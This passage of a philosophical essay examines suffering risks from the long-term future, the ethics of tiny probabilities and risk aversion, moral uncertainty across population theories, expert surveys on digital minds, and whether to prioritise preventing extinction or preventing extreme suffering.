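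Moral progress might not prevent this kind of harm either. Someone who predicted in 1921 that improving values would lead humans to cause less suffering over the next century would have been badly wrong. Meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years. Digital minds could be even harder to sympathise with than chickens, and their owners would have a financial reason to ignore their welfare.

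Competition may also favour the wrong values. Sotala and Gloor argue that the pressures shaping a civilisation push it in directions that are effectively random with respect to human welfare, and that random changes are more likely to harm the things we care about than to help them. The values that spread furthest need not be the kindest. Patient groups may spread further because they plan ahead, but a dictator who could live for thousands of years might also be very patient.

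Even thoughtful and generous descendants might want things that a suffering-focused person would regret. Most people are glad that life exists and might want more of it, even if that meant some terrible lives. If our descendants acted on our own considered values, the result could therefore be good on the total view and a disaster on a threshold view, and people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about which it was.

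A different worry is that it may take much less to make a future bad than to make it good. Many people think a good world needs things like love, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure. Thomas Hurka suggests that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure might be good but would not be very good, whereas one with only intense physical pain would be very bad. If he is right, a future with equal amounts of simple pleasure and simple pain would be bad overall. Someone who cares only about how pleasant or painful experiences are would not share this worry.

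Threats are a further problem for the argument from motives, because an agent can create suffering deliberately without valuing it. Hedonic Treader, a pseudonymous commenter on a blog post by Carl Shulman, adds that deliberate happiness and deliberate suffering may rise together. If powerful groups want to fill space with happy minds, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create suffering. Such threats are pointless if no powerful group cares about happiness or suffering, but then nobody will create blissful minds either. In the earlier example, if threats raised the energy spent on agony from one unit to nine, the total would fall below zero.

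Another commenter questions whether threats would be more common than promises to create extra pleasure. Cooperation might also prevent most threats, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz would expect. But even intelligent groups that would both gain from an agreement can fail to reach one, such as when neither believes what the other claims about its strength. So the argument from motives gives some reason for optimism about what people will create on purpose, but much less about by-products and conflict.

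### Does pleasure cost as much as pain?

The example with the digital workers also assumed that a unit of energy can produce as much happiness as suffering. In the post on which Hedonic Treader commented, Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, examines that assumption. He uses the word *hedonium* for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and *dolorium* for hardware that does the same for pain. If H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy and D is the pain that dolorium yields, the balance for a civilisation that makes enough of both is roughly

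(H × energy spent on hedonium) − (D × energy spent on dolorium).

On these assumptions, ordinary human and animal lives would hardly affect the total.

Shulman expects H and D to be equal, because pleasure and pain seem to place similar demands on a mind, such as links to memory and decision-making. The worst pains we know seem stronger than the best pleasures. He attributes this to evolution, because an animal loses far more from a deadly injury than it gains from a single act of sex, so it needs a stronger signal to avoid the injury. An engineer designing a mind would have no such reason to make pleasure weaker.

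If H equals D, the future is good on the total view as long as people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium. If 40 units of energy go to hedonium for each unit that goes to dolorium, the balance is 40 − 1 = 39. But if a unit of energy can produce 50 times as much suffering as happiness, the same split gives 40 − 50 = −10. If it can produce more happiness than suffering, even a small number of kind people could make up for a larger number of cruel ones. On a threshold view, dolorium is unacceptable whatever the balance.

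One commenter, Gwern, doubts that pleasure and pain take equal energy to produce, because there are far more ways for a body to go wrong than to go right and pain is much easier to cause than pleasure. Shulman replies that evolution linked pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not have the same link. His reply is convincing for a mind built solely to feel pleasure, but less so for a mind that enjoys only real achievements, since the outside world would also have to go well, which might take a great deal of energy.

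Knutsson questions whether the comparison makes sense. If someone asked whether fear or pride was more energy-efficient, we would first want to know what counted as a unit of each. One proposal defines a unit of pleasure or pain as the smallest difference that someone can notice. But it's unclear what this would mean for a fish, let alone for hardware that doesn't exist yet. And a machine that produced many noticeable differences might not be suffering much in any sense we care about. Knutsson also observes that dolorium could be easier to design or build than hedonium even if the two were equally energy-efficient. Shulman compares totals, which leaves open the possibility that pain could reach much greater intensities than pleasure, and intensity matters most on a threshold view.

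Some people would deny that hedonium is possible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses Epicurean views that, like tranquilism, rule out pleasure beyond contentment. On these views, H would be zero, and no amount of energy could produce anything better than a contented mind.

Minds that have to do useful work might not need pain. In principle, they could respond to greater and lesser degrees of happiness instead, an idea known as "gradients of bliss". Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* reaches no firm conclusion on whether this could work, and expresses doubt that our robot descendants would choose to implement it for altruistic reasons.

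### What experts expect of digital minds

Many of these arguments matter only if computers can be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people about this in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human.

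| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% likely |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% likely |
| By 2030? | 20% likely |
| By 2040? | 40% likely |
| By 2050? | 50% likely |
| By 2100? | 65% likely |
| Years from the first digital mind until all of them together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans | 5 |
| Years until they match a trillion humans | 10 |

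For the last two questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and arrive by 2040. Welfare capacity here means how much these minds could benefit or suffer, not how well their lives would actually go.

Estimates varied widely around these medians. The typical digital-minds researcher thought it about 50 per cent likely that someone would create a digital mind by 2040, while the typical forecaster put the chance at 15 per cent, though there were only seven forecasters. A few participants expected very slow growth, which raised the average time to match a billion humans to 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

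Participants who expected fast growth pointed out that software is easy to copy and that a company able to train one digital mind could probably run thousands or millions of them. One argument in the report assumes that each mind needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a trillion minds would need 10²⁷. Bostrom's figure for simulating a brain is a hundred times higher, so the same computing power would support only ten billion minds.

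Caviola and Saad also asked whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appeared. Of the 52 people who answered, 20 per cent expected it to be negative. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. Optimists thought that designers might build digital minds to enjoy their work, or that happier minds might be more productive. Pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and some worried about intense suffering during training, when a system might experience sharp rewards and punishments. Participants also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit, which would make neglect more likely.

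Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds especially likely or important. They mention a larger survey in which AI researchers and members of the American public both put the chance of conscious AI by 2050 at 50%, so their sample's estimates of timing may not be unusual. The sample's forecasts about welfare are harder to check. They cover only the first decade, when humans may still be in charge, so they are a poor guide to how digital minds would fare over millions of years.

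### Putting a probability on s-risks

Published probabilities for s-risks are scarce. The best known is Tomasik's estimate of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause a net increase in suffering. The estimate is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and it includes increases far too small to count as s-risks.

The survey does not support an estimate made by multiplying the 73 per cent chance that digital minds will ever exist by the 20 per cent of participants who expected their welfare to be negative, which would give about 15 per cent. The 20 per cent is a share of participants, not a probability that anyone gave, and those participants were also assuming that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. A negative total also might not involve severe suffering, since it could consist of mild boredom.

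The true probability of an s-risk could also be higher than such a calculation suggests because, as in Althaus and Gloor's example, an s-risk can occur in a mostly happy future. If a trillion digital minds existed and a tenth of them lived in agony, respondents to a survey only about net welfare could still rate this future as good.

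## Small probabilities, risk aversion and moral uncertainty

If we could have any of the five futures for certain, we could use a ranking of them to pick one. In practice we can only make some futures more or less likely, and we are rarely sure our ranking is right. So we also need to decide how much a tiny chance of an enormous outcome should count, how cautious to be, and how to act when we are unsure which ranking to accept.

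### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

On the total view, Flourishing is worth 1,000. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁵ lives at +10, with nobody otherwise, has an expected value of 10¹⁶ / 10¹² = 10,000. If we maximise expected value, we should give up Flourishing for a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing. This implication is called *fanaticism*, and Bostrom's estimates of future populations are more than large enough for it to arise in practice.

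In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to avoid. Suppose you are about to die, but you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each swap seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

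Under a *reckless* theory, you should make all the swaps. Under a *timid* theory, you should stop at some point, turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A third option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice has at least one of these features.

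The same problem arises for suffering. A theory that is reckless about suffering implies that many years of it for certain are better than a minute chance of sufficiently many more. A timid theory can imply that shortening the suffering enormously is not an improvement if it makes the suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to believe here, because it normally implies that extra years of misery matter less and less.

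If we maximise expected value, a theory that limits how good an outcome can be, such as the saturation view, is timid. Such limits have some independent support because, as Mogensen points out, they follow from natural extensions of the standard axioms of decision theory to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. But a limit also makes what we should choose depend on distant events that we cannot affect.

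For example, suppose that a world with total welfare T has the value T / (1,000 + |T|), which always lies between −1 and 1. We can add 1,000 units of welfare for certain, or take an even chance of adding 4,000 or nothing. If welfare in the rest of the universe adds up to zero, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. If welfare there adds up to −10,000 because of misery on distant planets, the certain option is worth −0.9 and the gamble about −0.88, so we should gamble. Mogensen notes that, with a similar function, someone who thinks the universe is full of suffering might be very willing to take risks with humanity's survival.

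Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, concludes that we should accept fanaticism. In his example, as Southan explains, we can give to a malaria charity that will certainly do a modest amount of good, or to research on positronium, an exotic kind of atom, which has a slim chance of producing astronomical value. Wilkinson assumes that more total value is better, but not that we should maximise expected value. He argues that anyone who always prefers the malaria charity must:

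- turn down some very attractive trades between probability and value;
- treat gambles with the same structure differently, or let absurdly small differences in probability matter;
- let events in ancient Egypt affect which gamble is better;
- sometimes refuse to rank two gambles even though they already know how they would rank them after learning more.

The third cost resembles the Egyptology objection to the average view. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2023) defends this part of his case against criticism from Russell and Goodsell.

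Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, would put the theory aside. He thinks it fails when values are huge, and notes that people have managed without it for almost all of history. Most of us would probably deal with the devil this way. But anyone who stops trading has to stop at some particular ticket, and so refuse ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1 per cent reduction in their chances. That is still timid, even though doing without a formal theory spares us from having to justify where we stop.

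### Are s-risks a case of Pascal's mugging?

In *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of happiness you name in return. If you think there is even one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, you can name an amount more than a trillion times as valuable as your wallet, so that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, contrast this with insuring a house, which is sensible even though the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1 per cent.

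S-risks involve vast suffering in unfamiliar circumstances, so they might seem closer to the mugging. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* allows that we might ignore extremely small probabilities, although any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. It argues that s-risks are not that improbable, partly because they could come about in many ways. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, we would still have to worry about factory farming on a cosmic scale.

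If there were 20 independent routes to an s-risk and each had a 0.5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 per cent. But if each had one chance in a trillion, the combined chance would be only about 20 in a trillion. So the number of routes matters only if some of them are reasonably likely. The routes are also not fully independent, because most require a civilisation that survives and grows much larger.

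The Center's other reasons are more helpful. Familiar causes have already produced enormous suffering, so an s-risk would not need a new kind of cause. Technology keeps adding ways to do harm, and a larger population would mean more potential victims. There are too few published estimates to give a reliable probability, but these reasons make it hard to treat it as negligible.

But they don't show how likely we are to prevent an s-risk. Suppose the chance of one is 1 per cent, everyone working on the problem could together reduce that chance by a hundredth, and you provide a ten-thousandth of their funding. Your donation then has about one chance in 100 million of making the difference. Someone who ignores probabilities that small has no reason to donate, but might also have no reason to vote or to give money to prevent extinction. It seems better to judge the project as a whole, which in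 this example has one chance in 10,000 of preventing an s-risk.

The mugger can also raise his offer to overcome whatever doubts you have. His word is the only evidence for the offer, whereas we can investigate s-risks by studying how institutions treat powerless beings or why groups carry out threats. Work on s-risks in general is therefore not a case of Pascal's mugging, though particular arguments for it might be. Tomasik's calculation about an AI with a reversed sign comes close, because a one-in-a-million chance of the worst possible outcome determines whether we should give an AI any concern for suffering.

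### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Many people are reluctant to gamble even when the probabilities aren't small. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks us to choose between 30 units of some good for certain and an even chance of 100 units or none. The gamble has an expected value of 50 units, but most of us would still think it reasonable to take the 30, even if every unit is worth as much as the one before.

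The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this. We list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add each improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The *risk-weighted expected value* is

v₁ + r(p₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …,

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least v₂, and so on. If r(p) is simply p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², we give the worst outcomes extra weight. Pettigrew's gamble is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so we should take the 30.

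Pettigrew applies the theory to human survival. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and his best and worst futures each have a population of ten billion for a billion years. The last two columns of the table show how much each future contributes to the value of the gamble.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution if r(p) = p | Contribution if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
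| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10¹¹ | About 10¹¹ | About 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ | 100 | 200 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ | −10¹² | −2 × 10¹² |

The expected value of the gamble is about 10¹⁴, far above the 10⁴ from certain extinction. But if we square the probabilities, the happy future gets very little weight, and the gamble is worth about −1.9 × 10¹². Extinction is then better, even though the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Mogensen reports that milder risk aversion gives the same result, as long as k is above about 1.38 in r(p) = pᵏ.

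Pettigrew also imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, painlessly. A donor who maximises expected value should support the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion happy years in expectation, but a sufficiently cautious donor who adds up welfare in the same way should support the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew is undecided about whether to accept this conclusion, and expects many people to see it as a reason to reject the total view or consequentialism.

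The figures are guesses, and the miserable future dominates partly because Pettigrew assumes it is as bad as the best future is good. A cautious person might also do better to reduce the chance of the miserable future without ending humanity. Mogensen adds that extinction is also a gamble, because animals or an artificial intelligence might outlast us.

His more surprising reply is that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can reduce the effect of caution. Suppose we can add two units of welfare for certain, or take an even chance of adding one or four. If r(p) = p² and nothing else exists, the gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, so the certain two units are better. Now suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that the welfare elsewhere is 0, a 60 per cent chance that it is 5 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10. If we include this welfare, adding two units for certain is worth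 5.4 and the gamble is worth 5.57, so the gamble is better.

Mogensen then returns to Pettigrew's futures and assumes a 60 per cent chance that welfare elsewhere totals zero, a 20 per cent chance that it totals 10²⁵ and a 20 per cent chance that it totals −10²⁵. Survival is then better than extinction even if r(p) = p²¹. He calls the assumption very crude, but the example shows that Pettigrew's result is fragile. It also shows that a cautious person has to consider how happy aliens are before deciding whether humanity should survive, which seems no more sensible than considering how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

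### Choosing for people who cannot tell us

Pettigrew offers two possible reasons to be cautious in moral choices. Perhaps each of us should apply our own attitude to risk to moral choices as well as selfish ones. Or perhaps we should follow the combined attitudes of the people our choice will affect, most of whom are probably cautious. Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She suggests this might mean caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Since we cannot ask future people about their attitudes to risk, we should be very careful on their behalf.

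Mogensen thinks this argument fails, and uses a lottery with 100 tickets to explain why. Each cell gives Afryea's welfare and then Beom-seok's.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.005 and 0.005 | 5.005 and 2.005 | 0.005 and 2.005 |
| Second | 2 and 0 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 0 |

If both people use r(p) = p², each prefers the second option. The second option gives Afryea 2 for certain, while the first is worth about 1.995 to her. The second is worth 0.05 to Beom-seok, and the first about 0.03. But whichever ticket comes up, total welfare is higher under the first option. So respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at each person's prospects separately, which can lead us to choose an outcome we know will be worse overall.

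It also doesn't work for the far future. To calculate a person's risk-weighted welfare, we need to know their welfare level in every possible outcome, and people who might never exist have no welfare level in the outcomes where they don't exist. Mogensen concludes that respect for others' attitudes gives us no reason to be cautious about human survival when we are judging how good outcomes are. His objection to Buchak's argument is strong, but someone could still be cautious because they think terrible outcomes deserve extra weight, whatever future people would say.

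Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, takes a different approach that doesn't require calculating the value of a gamble. He thinks it is harder to justify exposing someone to a risk if the possible harm is great, if they haven't consented, or if somebody else stands to gain. It is harder still if the gain is what he calls a *pure benefit*, one that doesn't relieve or prevent anything bad. For example, we may slightly endanger pedestrians by driving a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital and spare them chronic pain, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense.

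Settling space to create happy people seems to have all these features. Some of the people created might suffer terribly, and they could not have agreed to the risk. The happy people would probably be different individuals from those who suffer, as in the gamble between Flourishing and Hellish. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create a good future should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

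This is more plausible for space settlement than for extinction. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone also saves people alive today from suffering and death, so it is not a pure benefit. Knutsson would reply that we may then be protecting ourselves at the expense of later generations. But we don't usually think a doctor who saves a young patient is exposing that patient's descendants to risk. Knutsson also suggests that declining to create people may not count as imposing a risk on anyone, although he doesn't rely on this. Someone who thinks we are equally responsible for what we do and what we allow would find his argument less convincing.

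### When we are unsure which theory is right

The disagreements between theories of population ethics are so deep that nobody should be certain of any one of them. If we act only on the theory we find most likely, we could choose something that we are 90 per cent sure is much worse than an alternative, because when there are many theories, even our favourite might have only a 10 per cent chance of being right.

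Greaves and Ord examine an alternative called *expected moral value*. We multiply the value each theory gives an option by our confidence in that theory, then add up the results. If we are 60 per cent sure one option is slightly better and 40 per cent sure it is vastly worse, we should usually reject it.

Suppose we are 95 per cent confident in a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, and 5 per cent confident in the total view. The present generation of seven billion can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity survives, we expect seven billion people per century for a million years, or 7 × 10¹³ in all, with lives as good as ours.

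The sacrifice costs as much welfare as seven million lives contain. On the person-affecting view, this is the only effect that matters. On the total view, the lower risk is also worth 700 million lives, for a net gain of 693 million. The expected moral value, in millions of lives, is

0.95 × (−7) + 0.05 × 693 = 28.

So we should make the sacrifice, even though we are 95 per cent sure that it does more harm than good. With these figures, a little over 1 per cent confidence in the total view is enough. Greaves and Ord also estimate that for settling 100,000 planets, a confidence of about one in 100 million would be enough.

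They show that this happens more generally as populations grow. Adding one person with welfare +1 to a population that is happier on average adds 1 to the value of the outcome on the total view. On the average view it makes the outcome worse, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows. With a large enough population, the total view therefore determines the choice, however little confidence we have in it.

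Critical-level views, like the total view, add up welfare without limit, so the total view does not override them. If we divide our confidence equally between critical levels of 0 and 2, we should act as if the level were 1. Crowded is worth 2,000 with a level of 0 and −2,000 with a level of 2, so its expected moral value is zero. Mogensen finds this disturbing, because many lives may fall below even a modest critical level. If most future people had such lives, extinction would have the higher expected moral value, by a margin that grew with their number.

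Averaging across moral views might also make us more cautious. If we give some of our confidence to Buchak's risk-averse view and the rest to maximising expected value, and average the two, we will act as if we were mildly risk-averse. Mogensen knows of nobody who holds the opposite view, that we should be risk-seeking on behalf of future people.

### When one theory gives suffering enormous weight

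Greaves and Ord leave out theories that cannot rank every pair of outcomes, and they do not discuss suffering-focused views. They explain that, in their cases, a rival theory can resist the total view only if its opposition grows without limit as the population grows, and they doubt that any plausible theory meets this condition. But suffering-focused views can meet it, because a larger future may contain more suffering.

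A future made up of n copies of Mixed is worth 950n on the total view. On a weighted view that gives suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness, each copy is worth 1,000 − 50,000 = −49,000, so the future is worth −49,000n. If we are 2 per cent confident in the weighted view and 98 per cent confident in the total view, the expected moral value is 931n − 980n = −49n, which is worse than Empty. Because both theories' values are proportional to n, the size of the future does not affect which theory determines the result.

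This calculation assumes that a unit of happiness is equally valuable on both theories. We could instead assume that a unit of suffering is equally bad on both. On the weighted view, happiness would then matter a thousandth as much as on the total view, and each copy of Mixed would be worth 1 − 50 = −49. The table shows how confident we must be in a suffering-focused view before extinction has the higher expected moral value, if we place the rest of our confidence in the total view.

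| Suffering-focused view | Happiness equally good on both theories | Suffering equally bad on both theories |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering has 100 times the weight | 19% | 96% |
| Suffering has 1,000 times the weight | 1.9% | 95% |
| Suffering has a million times the weight | 0.002% | 95% |
| No happiness can make up for torment | Anything above zero | 95% |

The two theories don't determine which column to use. Greaves and Ord could compare the total view with a person-affecting view because both count the welfare of existing people in the same way. The total view and a weighted view differ on how happiness compares with suffering even within one person's life, so they share no such basis for comparison. Some philosophers conclude that we cannot compare values across theories at all, in which case expected moral value gives no answer.

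Others would rescale the theories to give them equal weight. If we do this separately for each choice, then whenever there are only two options, they differ in value by the same amount on every theory. As Mogensen points out, the total view can then no longer overwhelm the average view as populations grow. Between survival and extinction, we would follow whichever side had more than half of our confidence, so a threshold view with 2 per cent would lose. The drawback is that adding a third option can change how much weight each theory gets in comparing the first two.

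Without rescaling, the last row of the middle column has the alarming implication that a one-in-a-trillion chance that a threshold view is correct would be enough to make extinction better than a future with a single tormented life. Beckstead and Thomas similarly find that if we apply expected utility theory to our uncertainty about value, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes us reckless.

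Greaves and Ord accept that such results can count against the method. A minute degree of confidence that it is wonderful to set fire to cats for fun should not control what someone does. They think the total view is different, because it has serious defenders and deserves at least about 1 per cent confidence. But threshold views have serious defenders too, so we can't dismiss them as we dismiss the theory about cats.

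Like threshold views, the simplest lexical view gives something absolute weight. If we have some confidence in both, a future like Mixed could be infinitely good on the lexical view and infinitely bad on the threshold view, and we can't add these two values together.

Greaves and Ord think it would be reasonable to reject expected moral value, but they see more reason to change it only for extreme cases, just as we can refuse the mugger and still insure our homes. Such a change could stop a one-in-a-trillion confidence in a threshold view from determining every choice. It would not help someone who is 5 per cent confident that suffering matters a thousand times as much as happiness, since neither number is extreme enough to ignore. For that person, the choice between Mixed and Empty still depends on which unit the two theories share.

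## Preventing extinction, preventing suffering or improving the future

Someone who wants to help the far future can try to make humanity more likely to survive, to make the worst futures less likely, or to make good futures better. Which does the most good depends partly on how much weight suffering deserves and partly on what money and effort can achieve.

An invented example using the five futures helps to separate these questions. Suppose that if humanity survives, the chances of Flourishing, Mixed and Hellish are 80, 15 and 5 per cent respectively, and that extinction leads to Empty. A *survival programme* would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. A *steering programme* would leave that chance unchanged and move one percentage point of the overall probability from Hellish to Flourishing.

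Let each unit of suffering count w times as much as a unit of happiness. Flourishing is then worth 1,000, Mixed 1,000 − 50w and Hellish −500w, so the expected value of survival is

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.15 × (1,000 − 50w) + 0.05 × (−500w) = 950 − 32.5w.

The survival programme is worth a hundredth of this. The steering programme is worth a hundredth of the difference between Flourishing and Hellish, which is 10 + 5w.

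| Weight on suffering (w) | Survival programme | Steering programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the total view) | 9.2 | 15 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 60 |
| 50 | −6.8 | 260 |
| 100 | −23 | 510 |

Above a weight of about 29, the survival programme does more harm than good. The steering programme does good at every weight, and negative utilitarians and people who hold threshold views would support it too. So people who disagree about whether extinction would be a loss can still agree on steering. The main exception is people who hold the version of the procreation asymmetry that leaves Flourishing and Hellish unranked.

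They need not agree to fund steering first, because a point of steering might cost far more than a point of survival. On the total view, the survival programme is the better use of money if the same amount achieves more than about 1.6 points of survival for each point of steering. With a weight of 10, it would have to achieve almost ten points of survival per point of steering. With a weight above 29, the survival programme is not the better use of money, however little it costs.

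The calculation also leaves out people alive today, for whom sudden extinction would be a disaster whatever the value of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. They add that democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument to set policy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

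### The case for working on s-risks

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose prizes are possible futures. A few tickets win a future almost everyone would call a utopia, but others win suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more someone cares about suffering, the less they should want extra tickets, and the more they should want to remove the worst ones.

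An optimist might reply that if our descendants care about both happiness and suffering, they could create far more happiness than there would be suffering to prevent. Althaus and Gloor take this seriously but say it leaves out how much we can achieve. We would have to get nearly everything right to create a future with vast happiness and little suffering. They think avoiding the worst outcomes could be easier, just as it is easier to avoid one part of a target than to hit the bullseye.

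They also expect s-risks to receive too little attention. People dislike thinking about horrors. Preventing extinction also appeals to self-interest because it protects our own families, whereas the victims of an s-risk might be strange minds in the distant future. If few people work on a problem, some of the easiest ways to reduce it should still be available.

But a problem can also attract few people because nobody knows how to solve it. In a later post for AI alignment researchers, Gloor acknowledges that he and others took up s-risks because they would be so terrible, not because anyone had found a way to prevent them. Preventing one might require predicting how the world will work after very powerful AI has transformed it, and he says we have only brittle reasons to think we can. This weakens the comparison with the bullseye, since we can't steer away from an outcome without some idea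 of what leads to it.

### What the work consists of

Gloor's answer is to concentrate on the goals and habits of the first very powerful AI systems. An agent pursues its goals in many different circumstances, so shaping those goals may have a predictable effect even if little else about the future is predictable. His suggestions include:

- keeping AI designs far from any design that would seek out extreme suffering, so that no small error could turn one into the other;
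- training early systems to consider only the near future, or not to reason about distant superintelligences;
- preventing systems from developing something like human malevolence;
- making it easier for powerful systems to coordinate if there are several of them.

Most of this requires understanding how AI systems work internally, so Gloor thinks alignment researchers may be better placed to do it than people who prioritize s-risks. When he wrote, he thought it might be too early to design specific safeguards, and he asked alignment researchers to watch for when this became possible. Even someone who expects alignment to fail could contribute, because some misaligned systems would cause more suffering than others.

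Other work aims to change human values and institutions, for example by extending moral concern to more kinds of beings or by reducing political polarisation. This work needs less technical knowledge, but its effects will last only if humans stay in control.

Some projects affect both survival and the quality of the future. Althaus and Gloor expect greater global stability to help with both. They are less sure about disaster shelters, which might help humanity survive a catastrophe, but the civilization that survivors rebuild might have worse values and more dangerous arms races.

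We have no reliable estimate of how much any of these proposals would lower the probability of an s-risk. We can calculate the value of shifting one percentage point of probability from a worse future to a better one, but we don't know how many resources that would take.

### Does aligning AI reduce s-risks?

Like Tomasik, Gloor worries that progress in alignment could turn complete failures into near misses. He adds that this risk may depend on the method, and that an AI designed to perform one limited task may be less dangerous in this respect than one designed to learn everything humans value.

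It is also unclear what would happen if no researchers worked on alignment for altruistic reasons. AI companies would still try to make their systems do what people want, so near misses could happen anyway. Gloor concludes that nobody can say whether additional alignment work makes s-risks more or less likely.

He expects it to have a smaller net effect than work aimed directly at s-risks, because its good and bad effects partly cancel out. He therefore suggests combining the two, so that together they improve alignment and reduce s-risks on balance.

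The suggestion is sensible, but it relies on averages. Suppose alignment work has an even chance of lowering the probability of an s-risk by 2 percentage points or raising it by 1.9. On average, it lowers the probability by 0.05 points. Targeted work that reliably lowers it by 0.1 points has twice the expected effect, but doing both would still leave an even chance of raising the probability by 1.8 points. Research into which alignment methods carry which risks could therefore be more valuable than it appears from the small average effect.

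### Is extinction uniquely important?

Parfit asked us to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction rules out all later generations. His reasoning assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would eventually repopulate the Earth.

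Alexandrie and Eden (2023) question that assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which later became a chapter in the volume on longtermism edited by Greaves and colleagues. They grant that future lives will probably be good and that more good lives are better, but they raise an objection about population growth.

In this model, governments care only about people alive now. They divide their money so that an extra dollar saves the same expected number of present lives whichever risk they spend it on. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. Once governments have divided their money this way, an extra dollar therefore lowers the probability of the smaller catastrophe by ten times as much as it would lower the probability of extinction.

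Now suppose a donor cares about all generations. If the smaller catastrophe would leave every later generation a tenth smaller, the donor does equally well by spending on either risk. If the population would recover, preventing extinction is better. In general, the value of spending on a risk is proportional to its *long-term value ratio*:

share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

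Extinction has a ratio of 1. If a catastrophe would kill 10 per cent of people now but reduce the total number of present and future lives by only 1 per cent, its ratio is 0.1. If it would instead reduce that total by 15 per cent, its ratio is 1.5, and preventing it is a better use of money than preventing extinction.

The ratio depends on how many children the survivors have. If half the population died but land and machines remained, each survivor would have twice as much of both to work with, and wages would rise. Higher wages would make children easier to afford, but parents would also lose more income by taking time off work to raise them. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of how people respond.

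| Model | What determines family size | Population after the catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Norms about the ideal family | Stays lower by the same share | 1 |
| Malthusian | Income, limited by natural resources | Recovers | Below 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Income and the cost of parents' time | Partly recovers if under about 13% die; falls further if more die | Below or above 1 |

The Barro-Becker figures come from one set of standard assumptions. Under these assumptions, the ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35 per cent of people. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that some risks might have a ratio above 1.

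Only the Malthusian model clearly supports Parfit's assumption, and it describes modern societies poorly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. But it might become accurate again if evolution favours people who want large families, or if rapid growth driven by AI eventually runs into limits on land and energy.

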